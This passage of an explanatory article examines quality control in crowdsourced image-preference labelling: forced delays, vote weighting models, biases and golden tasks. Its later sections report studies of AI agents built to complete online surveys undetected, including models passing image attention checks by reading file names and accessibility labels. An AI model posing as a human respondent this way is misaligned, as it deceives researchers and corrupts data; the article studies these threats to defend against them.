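Requesters can cause some of the rushing. One worker told Huang and colleagues that very high pay makes people hurry to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. A cap on each person's work weakens that incentive. Kaskov and colleagues allowed each worker up to 200 tasks a day, mainly to get answers from a variety of people. Those tasks take less than 13 minutes at the average speed, so a worker who rushed would save a few minutes but couldn't earn any more that day.

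### Does removing fast workers improve the data?

None of the image studies that set a minimum completion time compared its results with and without the fast workers, so the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed. In Otani and colleagues' experiment, the fastest group agreed least and the slowest agreed most, but the groups also differed in experience and location.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no such link. Three annotators labelled tweets by sentiment and took nearly the same time whether all three agreed, two agreed or none did. They also sped up with practice, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Over the same period, each annotator gave longer runs of the same label, which might reflect fading attention or only the order of the tweets. Three people are too few to settle the question,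 but their speeding up shows the risk of basing a minimum time on training data. A requester who set the minimum at ten seconds, half the median training time, would have flagged more than half of the answers in the sixth batch.

The two findings are compatible if some workers are faster than others for different reasons than one worker answers some items faster than others. Otani and colleagues compared groups of people, who may have differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before answering. One person's fast and slow answers may differ mainly in how clear each item was. If so, a worker who is much faster than everyone else on the same pairs is worth checking, but a few fast answers from someone who usually works more slowly are not.

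A requester could test this without banning anyone by recording the time for each answer and later repeating the pairs each worker had answered fastest, with the sides swapped. Under the drift-diffusion model, a careful worker with clear preferences (v = 2) would have an 84 per cent chance of matching her earlier choices on all five of five repeated pairs, compared with 3 per cent for someone clicking at random.

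### Lower limits and forced delays

Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work for speed unless the time is humanly impossible. Toloka's advice to base the limit on the speed of random clicking leads to similarly low limits. Kaskov and colleagues' one-second rule is also close to the human minimum, since a person can hardly take in a picture, decide what it shows and tick the answers in less time. Such limits stop simple scripts and the fastest random clickers, but the requester still needs golden tasks or repeated pairs to find slower random clickers.

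A forced delay instead prevents people from answering too soon. Guimarães and Perona (2026) used one in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* when they asked 249 people recruited through Prolific whether generated pictures matched their prompts. The "Yes" and "No" buttons appeared only after the picture had loaded and a short delay had passed. The instruction pages were also briefly locked. Guimarães and Perona don't state how long the delay lasted, but a session of about 100 pictures, with two questions on each, took around 25 minutes including the instructions, an average of at most about 15 seconds per picture.

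All three raters agreed on whether the picture matched its prompt for 80.3 per cent of pictures, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. There was no comparison group without the delay, so we can't tell how much of this agreement the delay caused. People also agree more readily on whether a picture matches its prompt than on whether it is beautiful.

Unlike a ban, a forced delay doesn't cost any honest worker access, and it still lets someone with a strong preference express it. Starting the clock after the image loads also avoids a fault of ordinary page timers, which can count time spent waiting on a slow connection as time spent thinking.

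The delay also makes carelessness less profitable. Suppose a careful worker takes five seconds per pair and a random clicker takes half a second. If both earn the same amount per pair, the random clicker makes ten times as much per hour. With a three-second delay, the random clicker needs 3.5 seconds per pair and makes only about 1.4 times as much.

The delay takes up honest workers' time, which the requester should pay for. Adding one second to each of the 597,830 answers in the keyword study would have taken workers another 166 hours in total. The delay also hides differences between fast answers. Someone who decided in half a second and someone who decided in two seconds would both click just after the buttons appeared, so a requester who wants to use response times to measure strong preferences would have to drop the delay or keep it very short.

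## Two million votes with light screening

A requester can let almost everyone vote and collect so many answers that the careless ones barely matter, instead of trying to identify careless people. The labelling company Rapidata used this approach in 2024 to compare four image generators. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports more than two million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Both researchers work for Rapidata, which sells the service they were demonstrating.

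Rapidata finds its voters through mobile apps. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush can choose to answer a few questions instead of watching an advert. They receive no money, so operators of automated accounts have little reason to join, but users who want to get back to a game still have a reason to hurry.

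For each of 282 prompts, the researchers made four images with each generator and paired every image with the 12 from the other generators, giving 96 pairs per prompt. They collected 26 votes per pair on each of three questions: which image people preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd-looking things, and which better matched the caption.

```
96 pairs × 282 prompts × 26 votes × 3 questions = 2,111,616 votes
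```

Some sessions included a golden task (Rapidata calls it a "validation task") with an obvious answer. Rapidata could disqualify people who got it wrong. Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum time had to wait five seconds before continuing. According to Rapidata's *Finding the subjective truth*, a session had at most three tasks, including any validation task.

Sessions on the first two questions took 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per comparison if they contained three tasks. This pace isn't necessarily careless, because people in Papadopoulos and colleagues' laboratory study spent about as long looking at each pair. They also spent time reading the prompt, which Rapidata showed only for the caption question.

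The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and scaled the scores to add up to 100.

| Question | Flux.1 | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 5.2 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 29.86 | 24.17 | 23.98 | 21.99 |
| Plausibility | 29.61 | 22.92 | 23.37 | 24.09 |
| Match to the caption | 27.36 | 26.76 | 24.48 | 21.40 |

Flux.1 came first on all three questions, but by modest margins. Its preference score implies that people would choose its picture over DALL-E 3's about 55 per cent of the time. For matching the caption, the figure is 50.6 per cent.

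### Too few answers to judge anyone

The average participant cast about 15 votes, which means many people must have done several sessions. Averages like this often combine a few people who return frequently with many who don't. In a test that Rapidata ran in 2026, the median participant gave three answers.

Three answers are weak evidence of a person's accuracy. Even if all three came from validation tasks, a random clicker would get them all right one time in eight. With only one validation task, a random clicker would pass half the time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people click at random and the other 800 pass an obvious task 95 per cent of the time. Removing everyone who fails that task would exclude 100 random clickers and 40 careful people. Random clickers would then make up 12 per cent of those who remain, down from 20 per cent.

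This screening improves the crowd overall, although more than a quarter of the people removed were careful. We can learn even less about a person's taste from three choices between pictures.

However, people who cast only a few votes can't do much damage. A random clicker adds at most three answers in one Rapidata session, but could add 72 before the first check under Toloka's example rule.

### What repetition cures

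If a share c of the votes is random, and honest voters choose a picture with probability p, then

```
observed share = (1 − c) × p + c / 2
```

With 20 per cent random votes and an honest share of 70 per cent, the observed share is

```
(0.8 × 0.7) + 0.1 = 0.66
```

If a fraction c of the votes are random, they multiply the picture's lead over an even split by 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a lead of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16, which is still detectable given enough votes.

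Random votes shrink the measured lead, so the requester needs more votes to measure it equally well. If a share c of the votes is random, she needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many, which is 56 per cent more when a fifth are random and four times as many when half are.

Collecting many votes per pair works well when careful voters clearly prefer one picture. If they split 70–30, a majority of three careful voters picks the more popular picture 78 per cent of the time. With 26 votes, a fifth of them random, the majority picks it 95 per cent of the time if a coin toss settles ties. If all 26 votes were careful, the figure would be 98 per cent.

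A company test gives some idea of how large c is on Rapidata today. Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, put the same 300 questions with known answers to both crowds, such as which of two pictures showed the right number of ducks. Individual answers were correct 98.0 per cent of the time on Prolific and 91.6 per cent on Rapidata. If Rapidata's attentive users were as accurate as Prolific's workers, about 13 per cent random clicks would explain the difference. Mistakes by people glancing at a phone could also explain part of it.

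The majority answers from the two crowds were nearly identical. Prolific's were all correct with seven answers per question, while Rapidata's were 99.9 per cent correct with nine and all correct with 23. Teikari put the cost of 1,000 answers at $76 on Prolific and $4 on Rapidata, so Rapidata was much cheaper per question even with the extra answers. Rapidata ran the test itself, but it published the data. The result applies to questions of fact, where the majority answer can be checked, and doesn't show that the two crowds have the same taste.

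Random votes do more harm when many competitors are close together and each has few votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this with 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They replaced 10 per cent of the votes with random ones and followed three of the 64 chatbots. One fell from 36th place to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed 21st. This is consistent with the formula, which describes the average effect. The votes were spread across so many chatbots that chance differences in a few hundred were enough to reorder those ranked close together. Rapidata compared only four generators and had about 117,000 votes per question on each pair.

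Selectively removing votes can change a close ranking, even when the total number of votes is very large. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the most influential 0.003 per cent of votes was enough to change the top chatbot on Chatbot Arena. A quality check wouldn't normally pick out those votes, but one that mainly removes votes for one side could reverse a near tie. In Rapidata's preference results, deleting about 1,000 well-chosen votes out of 704,000 would put Midjourney ahead of DALL-E 3.

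### What repetition leaves in place

Repetition doesn't remove a bias that many voters share, such as the false 57–43 lead that a taste-based check produced in the earlier example.

Position bias is easier to correct. Suppose a share c of voters always clicks left, and everyone else chooses generator A with probability p. A's share depends on where its pictures appear:

```
A always on the right:     (1 − c) × p
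A always on the left:      (1 − c) × p + c
A on each side half the time:  (1 − c) × p + c / 2
```

If honest voters choose A 55 per cent of the time, but A is always on the right and 10 per cent of all voters always click left, A's share falls to 49.5 per cent. With a hundred thousand votes, the requester would be confident in the wrong winner. If she randomly shuffles the sides for each vote, A gets 54.5 per cent.

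Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen don't mention whether they shuffled the pictures' positions. Rapidata may well have done so, but shuffling matters for the closest results. If honest voters chose Flux.1 over DALL-E 3 on captions 50.6 per cent of the time, and Flux.1 always appeared in the less popular position, voters who always chose the other side could reverse the order by making up just over 1 per cent of the total.

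Requesters can cause position bias themselves. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) analysed 52,043 comparisons of image quality by 342 people. For one set of images, the people its method flagged all chose left every time. The researchers then found that the platform selected the left button by default, so a lazy worker only had to submit the page.

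Attentive people can also favour a position. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers chose which of several astronomical images most resembled a reference image. They tended to favour images placed nearer the reference, especially when the choices were very similar. Their scores on golden questions also depended partly on where the right answer appeared. The effect on the final results was small because each image appeared in every position on different pages.

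Faulty pictures are another problem that extra votes can't fix. After finishing the Rapidata study, the researchers found that an error had spoiled 19 of the prompts for Stable Diffusion, which then produced bland or senseless pictures. They estimated that this affected 1.5 per cent of comparisons, a share they considered negligible. But 19 prompts are 6.7 per cent of the total, and Stable Diffusion appears in half of the comparisons. If all of its pictures for those prompts were faulty, the error affected 3.4 per cent of comparisons.

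The difference could change the ranking. Stable Diffusion's preference score implies that it wins about 48 per cent of votes against Midjourney. If the higher rate is right and voters chose the faulty pictures less than about 18 per cent of the time, removing those pictures would put Stable Diffusion ahead. At the researchers' lower estimate, Midjourney would stay ahead. Refitting the scores without the 19 prompts would show which model ranks higher.

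The researchers also argue that their large, international crowd reduces the risk of bias. Light screening keeps more kinds of people in the data, and the range of countries is much wider than in most of the studies above. But Africa was over-represented and Asia slightly under-represented, and the crowd included only people who used a suitable app and chose the task over an advert.

### Weighting workers instead of removing them

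A requester can give some workers' votes less weight instead of banning those workers or counting every vote equally. CrowdBT, the model suggested earlier for re-analysing the keyword study, does this. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, and they define a worker's reliability q as the chance that the worker agrees with the "true" preference.

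The computer first fits the scores as if every worker were reliable. It then adjusts each worker's q according to how well their votes agree with those scores, refits the scores and repeats both steps. Votes from a worker with q = 0.5 don't affect the scores, while each vote from a worker with q = 0 counts for the item the worker rejected.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which 100 workers gave a total of 4,000 answers comparing 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly. For the last column, the researchers estimated each worker's starting reliability from five golden pairs.

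| Average reliability | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, trusting everyone at first | CrowdBT with five golden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 67% | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 33% | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

When most workers were wrong, CrowdBT produced nearly the reverse of the right order with high confidence, unless golden pairs were used to identify reliable workers. Adding five golden pairs is an easy safeguard when the job has right answers, but in a job about taste, those pairs could determine which of two groups the model treats as reliable.

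The gain on real data was smaller. On CrowdFlower, another labelling platform, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. CrowdBT ranked 69.8 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model did slightly worse, at 66.9 per cent, because it discarded the size of each majority.

CrowdBT suits workers who give many answers. If a worker has cast only one vote, against the favourite, the basic model fits best at q = 0 and would therefore count that vote for the favourite. Chen and colleagues also developed a version that starts by strongly assuming each worker is reliable, which limits the influence of a single answer. Rapidata's contributors take part only briefly, so their votes would need some protection of this kind.

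When the sides are shuffled, CrowdBT treats a habitual left-clicker as random and ignores all their votes. This is reasonable for a worker who never looks at the images, but it wastes useful votes from one who judges most pairs carefully and clicks left only when tired.

FactorBT, the model in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, tries to keep the careful part. When position is the only bias, it gives

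```
chance of choosing i over j = g × p_i / (p_i + p_j) + (1 − g) × 1 / (1 + e^(−r × x))
```

Here g is the chance that the worker judges the items themselves, and r is the strength of the worker's bias towards the left. x is 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.

Bugakova and colleagues added simulated left-clickers to the reading data until there were as many of them as real workers. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy held steady. It was also the most accurate before the simulated workers were added, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias.

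The researchers then ran tests with pairs of search result pages in which one page was meant to be clearly better. One test compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's. Only factorBT and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model always ranked Google higher, however many left-clickers the researchers added.

In another test, half of the simulated spammers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and CrowdBT both found the right winner, but CrowdBT's results were steadier, which the researchers couldn't explain. Yandex was the right answer, so CrowdBT may have benefited from giving weight to the spammers who always chose it.

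A requester using factorBT must decide which features are irrelevant. Position is a safe choice, since nobody prefers a picture because it is on the left. But a worker who keeps choosing bright pictures may simply like them, so listing brightness as a bias could remove a real preference from the scores.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to evaluators' biases in crowdsourced comparisons. It also develops further methods for biases shared by groups of evaluators.

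### When a minority looks unreliable

CrowdBT assumes that there is one true order. Suppose 80 per cent of a crowd chooses bright pictures over muted ones 90 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent does so 10 per cent of the time. Across the whole crowd, bright pictures get

```
(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74%
```

With enough answers from each worker, CrowdBT can fit this pattern by setting q to 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one. It then reverses the smaller group's votes and estimates that people choose bright pictures 90 per cent of the time. Banning the workers who like muted pictures would only have removed their votes, whereas CrowdBT counts most of those votes as support for bright pictures.

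*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a similar problem with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. The annotators gave one of two labels to each of 500 items, and sometimes answered at random. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and four standard reliability models still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's labels wrong.

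The NUTMEG model estimates a separate correct label for each group and treats answers as careless when they depart from those of the annotator's own group. It recovered most of the minority's labels, and its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard model that assumes a single correct label. Ivey and colleagues warn that a requester using a standard model may mistake disagreement between groups for poor work.

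To use NUTMEG, the requester must know which group each worker belongs to. Rapidata records country, language and sometimes age and gender, but a preference for muted colours may not depend on any of these. Researchers could instead group workers by their past choices, but this again requires more than a few answers from each worker.

Weighting votes by workers' estimated reliability remains common. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) used MACE to weight votes in 47,320 comparisons of written answers, even though it had already restricted the work to people with a 99 per cent approval rate and at least 500 completed tasks.

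### Rapidata's newer scoring system

Since the 2024 benchmark, Rapidata has continued to run large studies and has made its quality control more elaborate. Its *Research* (2026) lists a January 2025 dataset with 1.5 million annotations from more than 150,000 people, and an October 2026 test of whether people could recognise AI-generated images.

People must now pass qualification tasks, and each receives a reliability score between 0 and 1. According to Rapidata's *Interpreting the Results*, the score depends on how well a person does on tasks with known answers and how hard those tasks are. In each comparison, the picture whose voters have the higher total score wins. In one of Rapidata's published examples, the voters' scores range from 0.30 to 0.85, so one voter with the highest score outweighs two with the lowest.

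If the qualification tasks reward a particular taste, people who share it will have more influence on every later vote. Requesters can check for this because Rapidata gives them the plain vote counts alongside the weighted totals. If the two often produce different winners, the requester should examine the qualification tasks before trusting the weights.

Rapidata can also stop collecting votes once voters' combined scores give a high enough level of confidence, which typically takes about four answers on a very clear task. Rapidata's *Early Stopping* recommends this only when there is a clear correct answer, and gives "Which image do you prefer?" as an example of a question without one. This warning is sound, because if the platform stopped whenever the first four voters agreed, it would record a pair that splits voters 70–30 as unanimous about a quarter of the time.

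### A test that nobody had to take

Even light screening may change who does a job. Krause, Hall and Caton, in *Is Quality Control Pointless?*, recruited 269 people on CrowdFlower for three language tasks: rating how similar two words were, answering questions and translating text. They ran each task under five conditions, with 16 to 20 people in each combination:

- no quality control
- a prominent announcement of an entry test that never took place
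- a real entry test with a pass mark of 80 per cent
- automatic feedback on each answer
- feedback from a hidden human observer

Two judges who didn't know which condition each answer came from rated every answer from 0 to 1. Average quality was 0.63 without quality control and between 0.78 and 0.80 under each of the other four conditions, so the fake test worked as well as the real one. The researchers classed anyone who averaged below 0.6 as underperforming, which included 42 per cent of people working without quality control and 5 per cent of people in the other conditions.

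Krause and colleagues conclude that people who expect to do poor work avoid jobs with a test, but the same results could occur if announcing the test made people try harder. A requester could separate these explanations by recruiting everyone with the same advert, then announcing the test to a random half after they had accepted the job. If the announcement mainly deterred people, more of that half would leave, whereas if it mainly increased effort, few would leave and those who stayed would still do better work than the other half.

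The researchers doubt that announcing a test without giving it would work for long, since workers would soon notice that it never came. They also caution that results may differ for tasks outside language. Rapidata's users also differ from these workers, because they spend only a few seconds and have no pay to lose.

Unlike a real exam, an announcement has no answer key, so it can't reject anyone for their taste in pictures. That is an advantage in preference labelling, but the announcement could still put off careful people who dislike tests or have lost work to unfair ones.

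## Wrong or biased answers that pass the checks

Golden tasks, qualification tests and minimum completion times mainly catch workers who don't look at the images. They do little to catch workers who look carefully but are swayed by something irrelevant, or who have an AI model answer for them, because both groups can pass every golden task at a believable speed.

### Attentive workers who miss mistakes

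*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how writing style sways attentive workers. People on Prolific read summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and repetition, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

To test attention, the researchers sometimes paired a text with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated the mismatched text lower more than 97 per cent of the time. Someone choosing scores out of five at random would do so 40 per cent of the time, because the two scores would be equal one time in five and the mismatched text would score lower in half of the remaining cases. If attentive workers always noticed the mismatch, at most about 5 per cent of the ratings were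 random.

These workers still made systematic mistakes. They reported more factual errors and contradictions in the mismatched texts, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a text false or contradictory. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression influenced the workers' other judgements. Factual errors also lowered the overall scores much less than a refusal to answer did.

In another experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write cautiously or confidently. They themselves checked a sample of the texts for errors and compared the results with the workers' reports. The table leaves out refusals.

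| Tone | Texts with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In the cautious texts, workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in the confident texts they reported only about one for every 11 the researchers reported. The researchers' percentages appear to come from small samples (48, 59 and 57 texts), so the rise in their column could be due to chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis. Even so, they found no sign that the confident texts were more accurate, although the workers' reports suggested they were.

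Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good texts sound more assertive. The attention check couldn't reveal whether assertiveness swayed the workers, because a worker can notice that a text answers the wrong request without checking any facts.

### Attractive faces and image quality

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a similar effect in pictures. Its 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, then rated how attractive each face was. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real photographs, which largely excluded differences in generation quality.

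Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, and the effect was stronger in the aesthetic group. Slower participants showed somewhat less bias, but that difference could be due to chance.

The wording of the question determines whether this counts as a bias. Choosing the more attractive face is an honest answer when participants are asked to rank by aesthetic preference, but a mistake when they are asked to rank by fidelity and the two photographs are equally sharp and realistic, as the researchers assumed. Flattering light or better focus can also make a person look more attractive, so some participants may have been responding to real differences between the photographs.

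To see how this could affect a public ranking, the researchers simulated Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a logarithmic scale. Attractive AI-generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 points, equivalent to winning 67 per cent of comparisons. More attractive real faces led AI-generated ones by only 12 points, or 52 per cent. The two cases aren't symmetrical, though, because the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first and only 10 in the second.

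The bias also appears in reward models. The researchers edited one facial feature at a time and recorded how the scores changed. Of the 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. ImageReward's annotators were told to put realism and harmlessness first in most cases, which may have limited the bias, although the reward models also differ in other ways.

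Mannering and colleagues studied only faces, so their results don't show how strongly colour, detail or resolution affects people's choices. A requester could test for colour bias by making two copies of a picture, one with stronger colours, and asking workers which matches the prompt better. If the prompt doesn't mention colour, unbiased workers should choose each copy about equally often.

### Separating dissent from carelessness

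People who share a bias agree with one another, so a filter based on agreement will keep them. The same filter may remove an honest person with unusual taste. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) traces disagreement to poor work or task design, ambiguous material and real differences in perspective. A requester can't tell from the clicks alone which of these caused a disagreement.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well common filters identify spammers. They needed data on subjective questions that still included known spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. The other was Huang, Fleisig and Klein's survey of Mechanical Turk workers, which had 207 respondents, including 40 spammers. Earlier researchers had identified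 the spammers in both datasets by combining several kinds of evidence.

The filters scored each person with MACE, with a similar system called CrowdTruth, or by average agreement with everyone else, and then removed the lowest scorers. Fleisig and colleagues counted how many people each filter correctly classified as honest or as spammers. Keeping everyone would classify 85 per cent of people correctly in the first dataset and 81 per cent in the second, so a filter improves on that only if it removes more spammers than honest people.

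On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone. Every filter removed at least as many honest people as spammers, however many people it removed. On the harmful-language data, MACE and the agreement score helped slightly, and worked best when they removed 2 to 4 per cent of people, or about three to five. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5 per cent.

The filters did badly partly because most real spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which often matches the majority when most items are harmless. In image comparison, shuffling the sides deals with workers who always click left, but a worker who always picks the brighter picture without reading the prompt could still agree with the majority very often. She would then score as more reliable than a careful worker who likes muted colours.

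Leaving all the spam in place can also do harm. Ivey and colleagues ran simulations with a model that learns a separate answer for each group. Accuracy on the minority's answers fell by an average of about 4 per cent as the spam rate rose from zero to 25 per cent. The minority had supplied less data, so there were fewer honest answers to outweigh the spam.

### When workers recognise golden tasks

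A worker who can tell which tasks are golden can put effort into only those and still pass the checks. de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, point out that workers who compare notes can notice which items keep recurring. Their example is students grading one another's homework, who talk to each other and remember distinctive work. The risk grows as a requester reuses a golden task more often, and in the age dataset each golden pair appeared about 400 times. Workers may also recognise a golden pair because it is much easier than the pairs around it.

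Golden-task accuracy overstates the quality of a worker's other answers if the worker can recognise some of the golden pairs. A worker who recognises half of them and clicks at random on everything else will, on average, get 75 per cent of the golden pairs right, which is the pass mark in Toloka's example.

de Alfaro and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. The closest measurement comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, who invited independent experts to build AI agents that could complete a survey without being detected. The researchers' tests caught every completed survey by agents whose designers hadn't seen the questions. They never caught the agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. The experiment involved programs and a questionnaire, so it can't show how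 much people gain by recognising golden pairs, but it does show how much a check can depend on secrecy.

### How common AI-generated answers are

The same study offers some of the best evidence on automated answers. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and many of the agents failed. These included checks of typing patterns, hidden instructions that only software would read, and questions few people could answer unaided. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

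| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. If every agent fails and 2.4 per cent of real people do too, about 40 per cent of the Mechanical Turk respondents were agents:

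```
(41.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = about 40%
```

This could be too high, because people at home may look up answers or paste text, or too low, because a well-designed agent may pass.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who used a chatbot to help them answer a survey about drones. They paid 250 US workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, and recorded typing, copying and pasting. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8 per cent of Prolific participants and 84 per cent of Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. They had no proof in individual cases, and they counted everyone who reported using AI, including people who may have ticked that box at random.

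The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. A minimum-time rule would have missed most of them. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others, even though current chatbots could answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

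These figures come from surveys. In image comparison, using AI saves little effort unless a program completes the whole job, and the incentive then depends on what the program costs to run. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that evaded every test cost $6.23 to run for each survey, which paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person. A program that only has to choose between two pictures may be much cheaper.

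### A survey that included image comparisons

Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested automated respondents on a survey with a page of images. Four questions required a choice between two pictures, and another image question served as an attention check. The researchers shuffled which side each picture in a pair appeared on. All five questions had right answers, so the study covers image comparison but not preference.

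Three small language models passed the attention checks in every run, even though they couldn't see the pictures. They worked out the answers from descriptive text in the web page's code, such as file names and labels for blind users. Without these clues, the models' accuracy fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

They then tried three models that could see the screen. Two never finished the survey. The third still did well on the attention check without the clues, and lost much less accuracy on the other image questions than the text-only models did. All these models were small enough to run on one machine with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

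Removing the clues is easy, but descriptive labels also help blind people use a page. That benefit matters less in a task about how pictures look than in an ordinary survey.

### Why an obvious pair is easy for a vision model

A worker who only glances at the screen, or a model that roughly estimates picture quality, can pass a golden pair with an obvious answer.

Suppose a model estimates the difference in quality between two pictures, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. It picks the better picture 62 per cent of the time on an ordinary pair that differs by 0.3 points, and 99.9 per cent of the time on a golden pair that differs by three points. As with the workers in the age study, a nearly perfect score on golden pairs would be very weak evidence of the model's accuracy on close pairs.

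Telling a sharp photograph from a grey smear also takes no knowledge of human taste. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out more generally that researchers designed attention checks for inattentive people, before they had to worry about programs that follow complex instructions. According to Panda and colleagues, an automated respondent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood evaded about 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks.

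If AI answers get into the training data for a reward model, the reward model partly learns the biases of the AI model that produced them. If that AI model favours attractive faces, as PickScore does, the requester would be paying for more of that bias and recording it as human preference.

### Fresh and varied golden tasks

Using new golden pairs makes it harder for workers to recognise them. For a job on the references in Wikidata, a public database, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages*, created golden tasks by answering 45 of the 385 items by hand for each of six languages. They calculated that a worker who stayed within the expected workload had a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a repeated set of golden tasks. This makes remembered answers less useful, but workers could still tell one another the answers.

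Image generators can produce new pairs almost for free, but checking them takes time. Spending five seconds checking a different golden pair for each of the age study's 83,400 pages would have taken about 116 hours. The workers spent around 530 hours on the whole job.

The mismatched texts in the study by Hosking and colleagues suggest a golden task that depends less on taste. A requester could have one generator draw "a red bicycle" and "a sleeping cat", show both pictures under the bicycle prompt, and ask workers which one matches it. Both pictures come from the same generator, so the right answer doesn't favour one generator's style. The task wouldn't work if the question were only about beauty, because a worker could honestly prefer the cat. A vision model would also pass this check easily.

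Harder golden tasks reveal more about a worker's skill, provided the answers are known. In the age study, attentive people should get about 94 per cent of pairs right when the gap is six to ten years. With a pass mark of eight out of ten on such pairs, 98 per cent of them would pass, compared with 5 per cent of workers who could judge only much larger gaps and guessed the rest. But any mistake in the recorded ages does more damage with harder tasks, because wrong answers no longer look surprising.

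In preference labelling, making golden pairs harder usually means choosing pictures closer in quality, which brings back the problem of selecting workers by taste. The requester can still vary the difficulty of questions whose answers she can verify, such as whether a picture shows four dogs or five.

### Repeated pairs

The repeated pairs suggested earlier, shown well apart and with the sides swapped, don't require the requester to choose an answer. If a worker would choose a particular picture with probability p each time, and doesn't remember the pair, the chance that both choices match is

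```
p² + (1 − p)²
```

If a labeller chooses a given image in a pair with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers, the two answers to a repeated pair match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5 per cent when p is 0.95, but only 52 per cent when p is 0.6. A test might use ten repeated pairs and require at least eight matches to pass.

| Worker | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
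| Clear preference on every pair (p = 0.95) | 94% |
| Looks carefully, but finds every pair close (p = 0.6) | 7% |
| Clicks at random | 5% |

The test doesn't favour any particular taste, but it works badly when the pictures are so similar that a careful person's answers look random. The requester therefore needs pairs on which each worker probably has a clear preference, and these pairs may differ from worker to worker.

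Checking consistency by repeating pairs misses anyone who follows a fixed rule. Someone who always clicks the brighter picture will choose the same image each time, and so will a program that always scores a given pair the same way. Treating perfect consistency as suspicious would be unfair to people with firm preferences.

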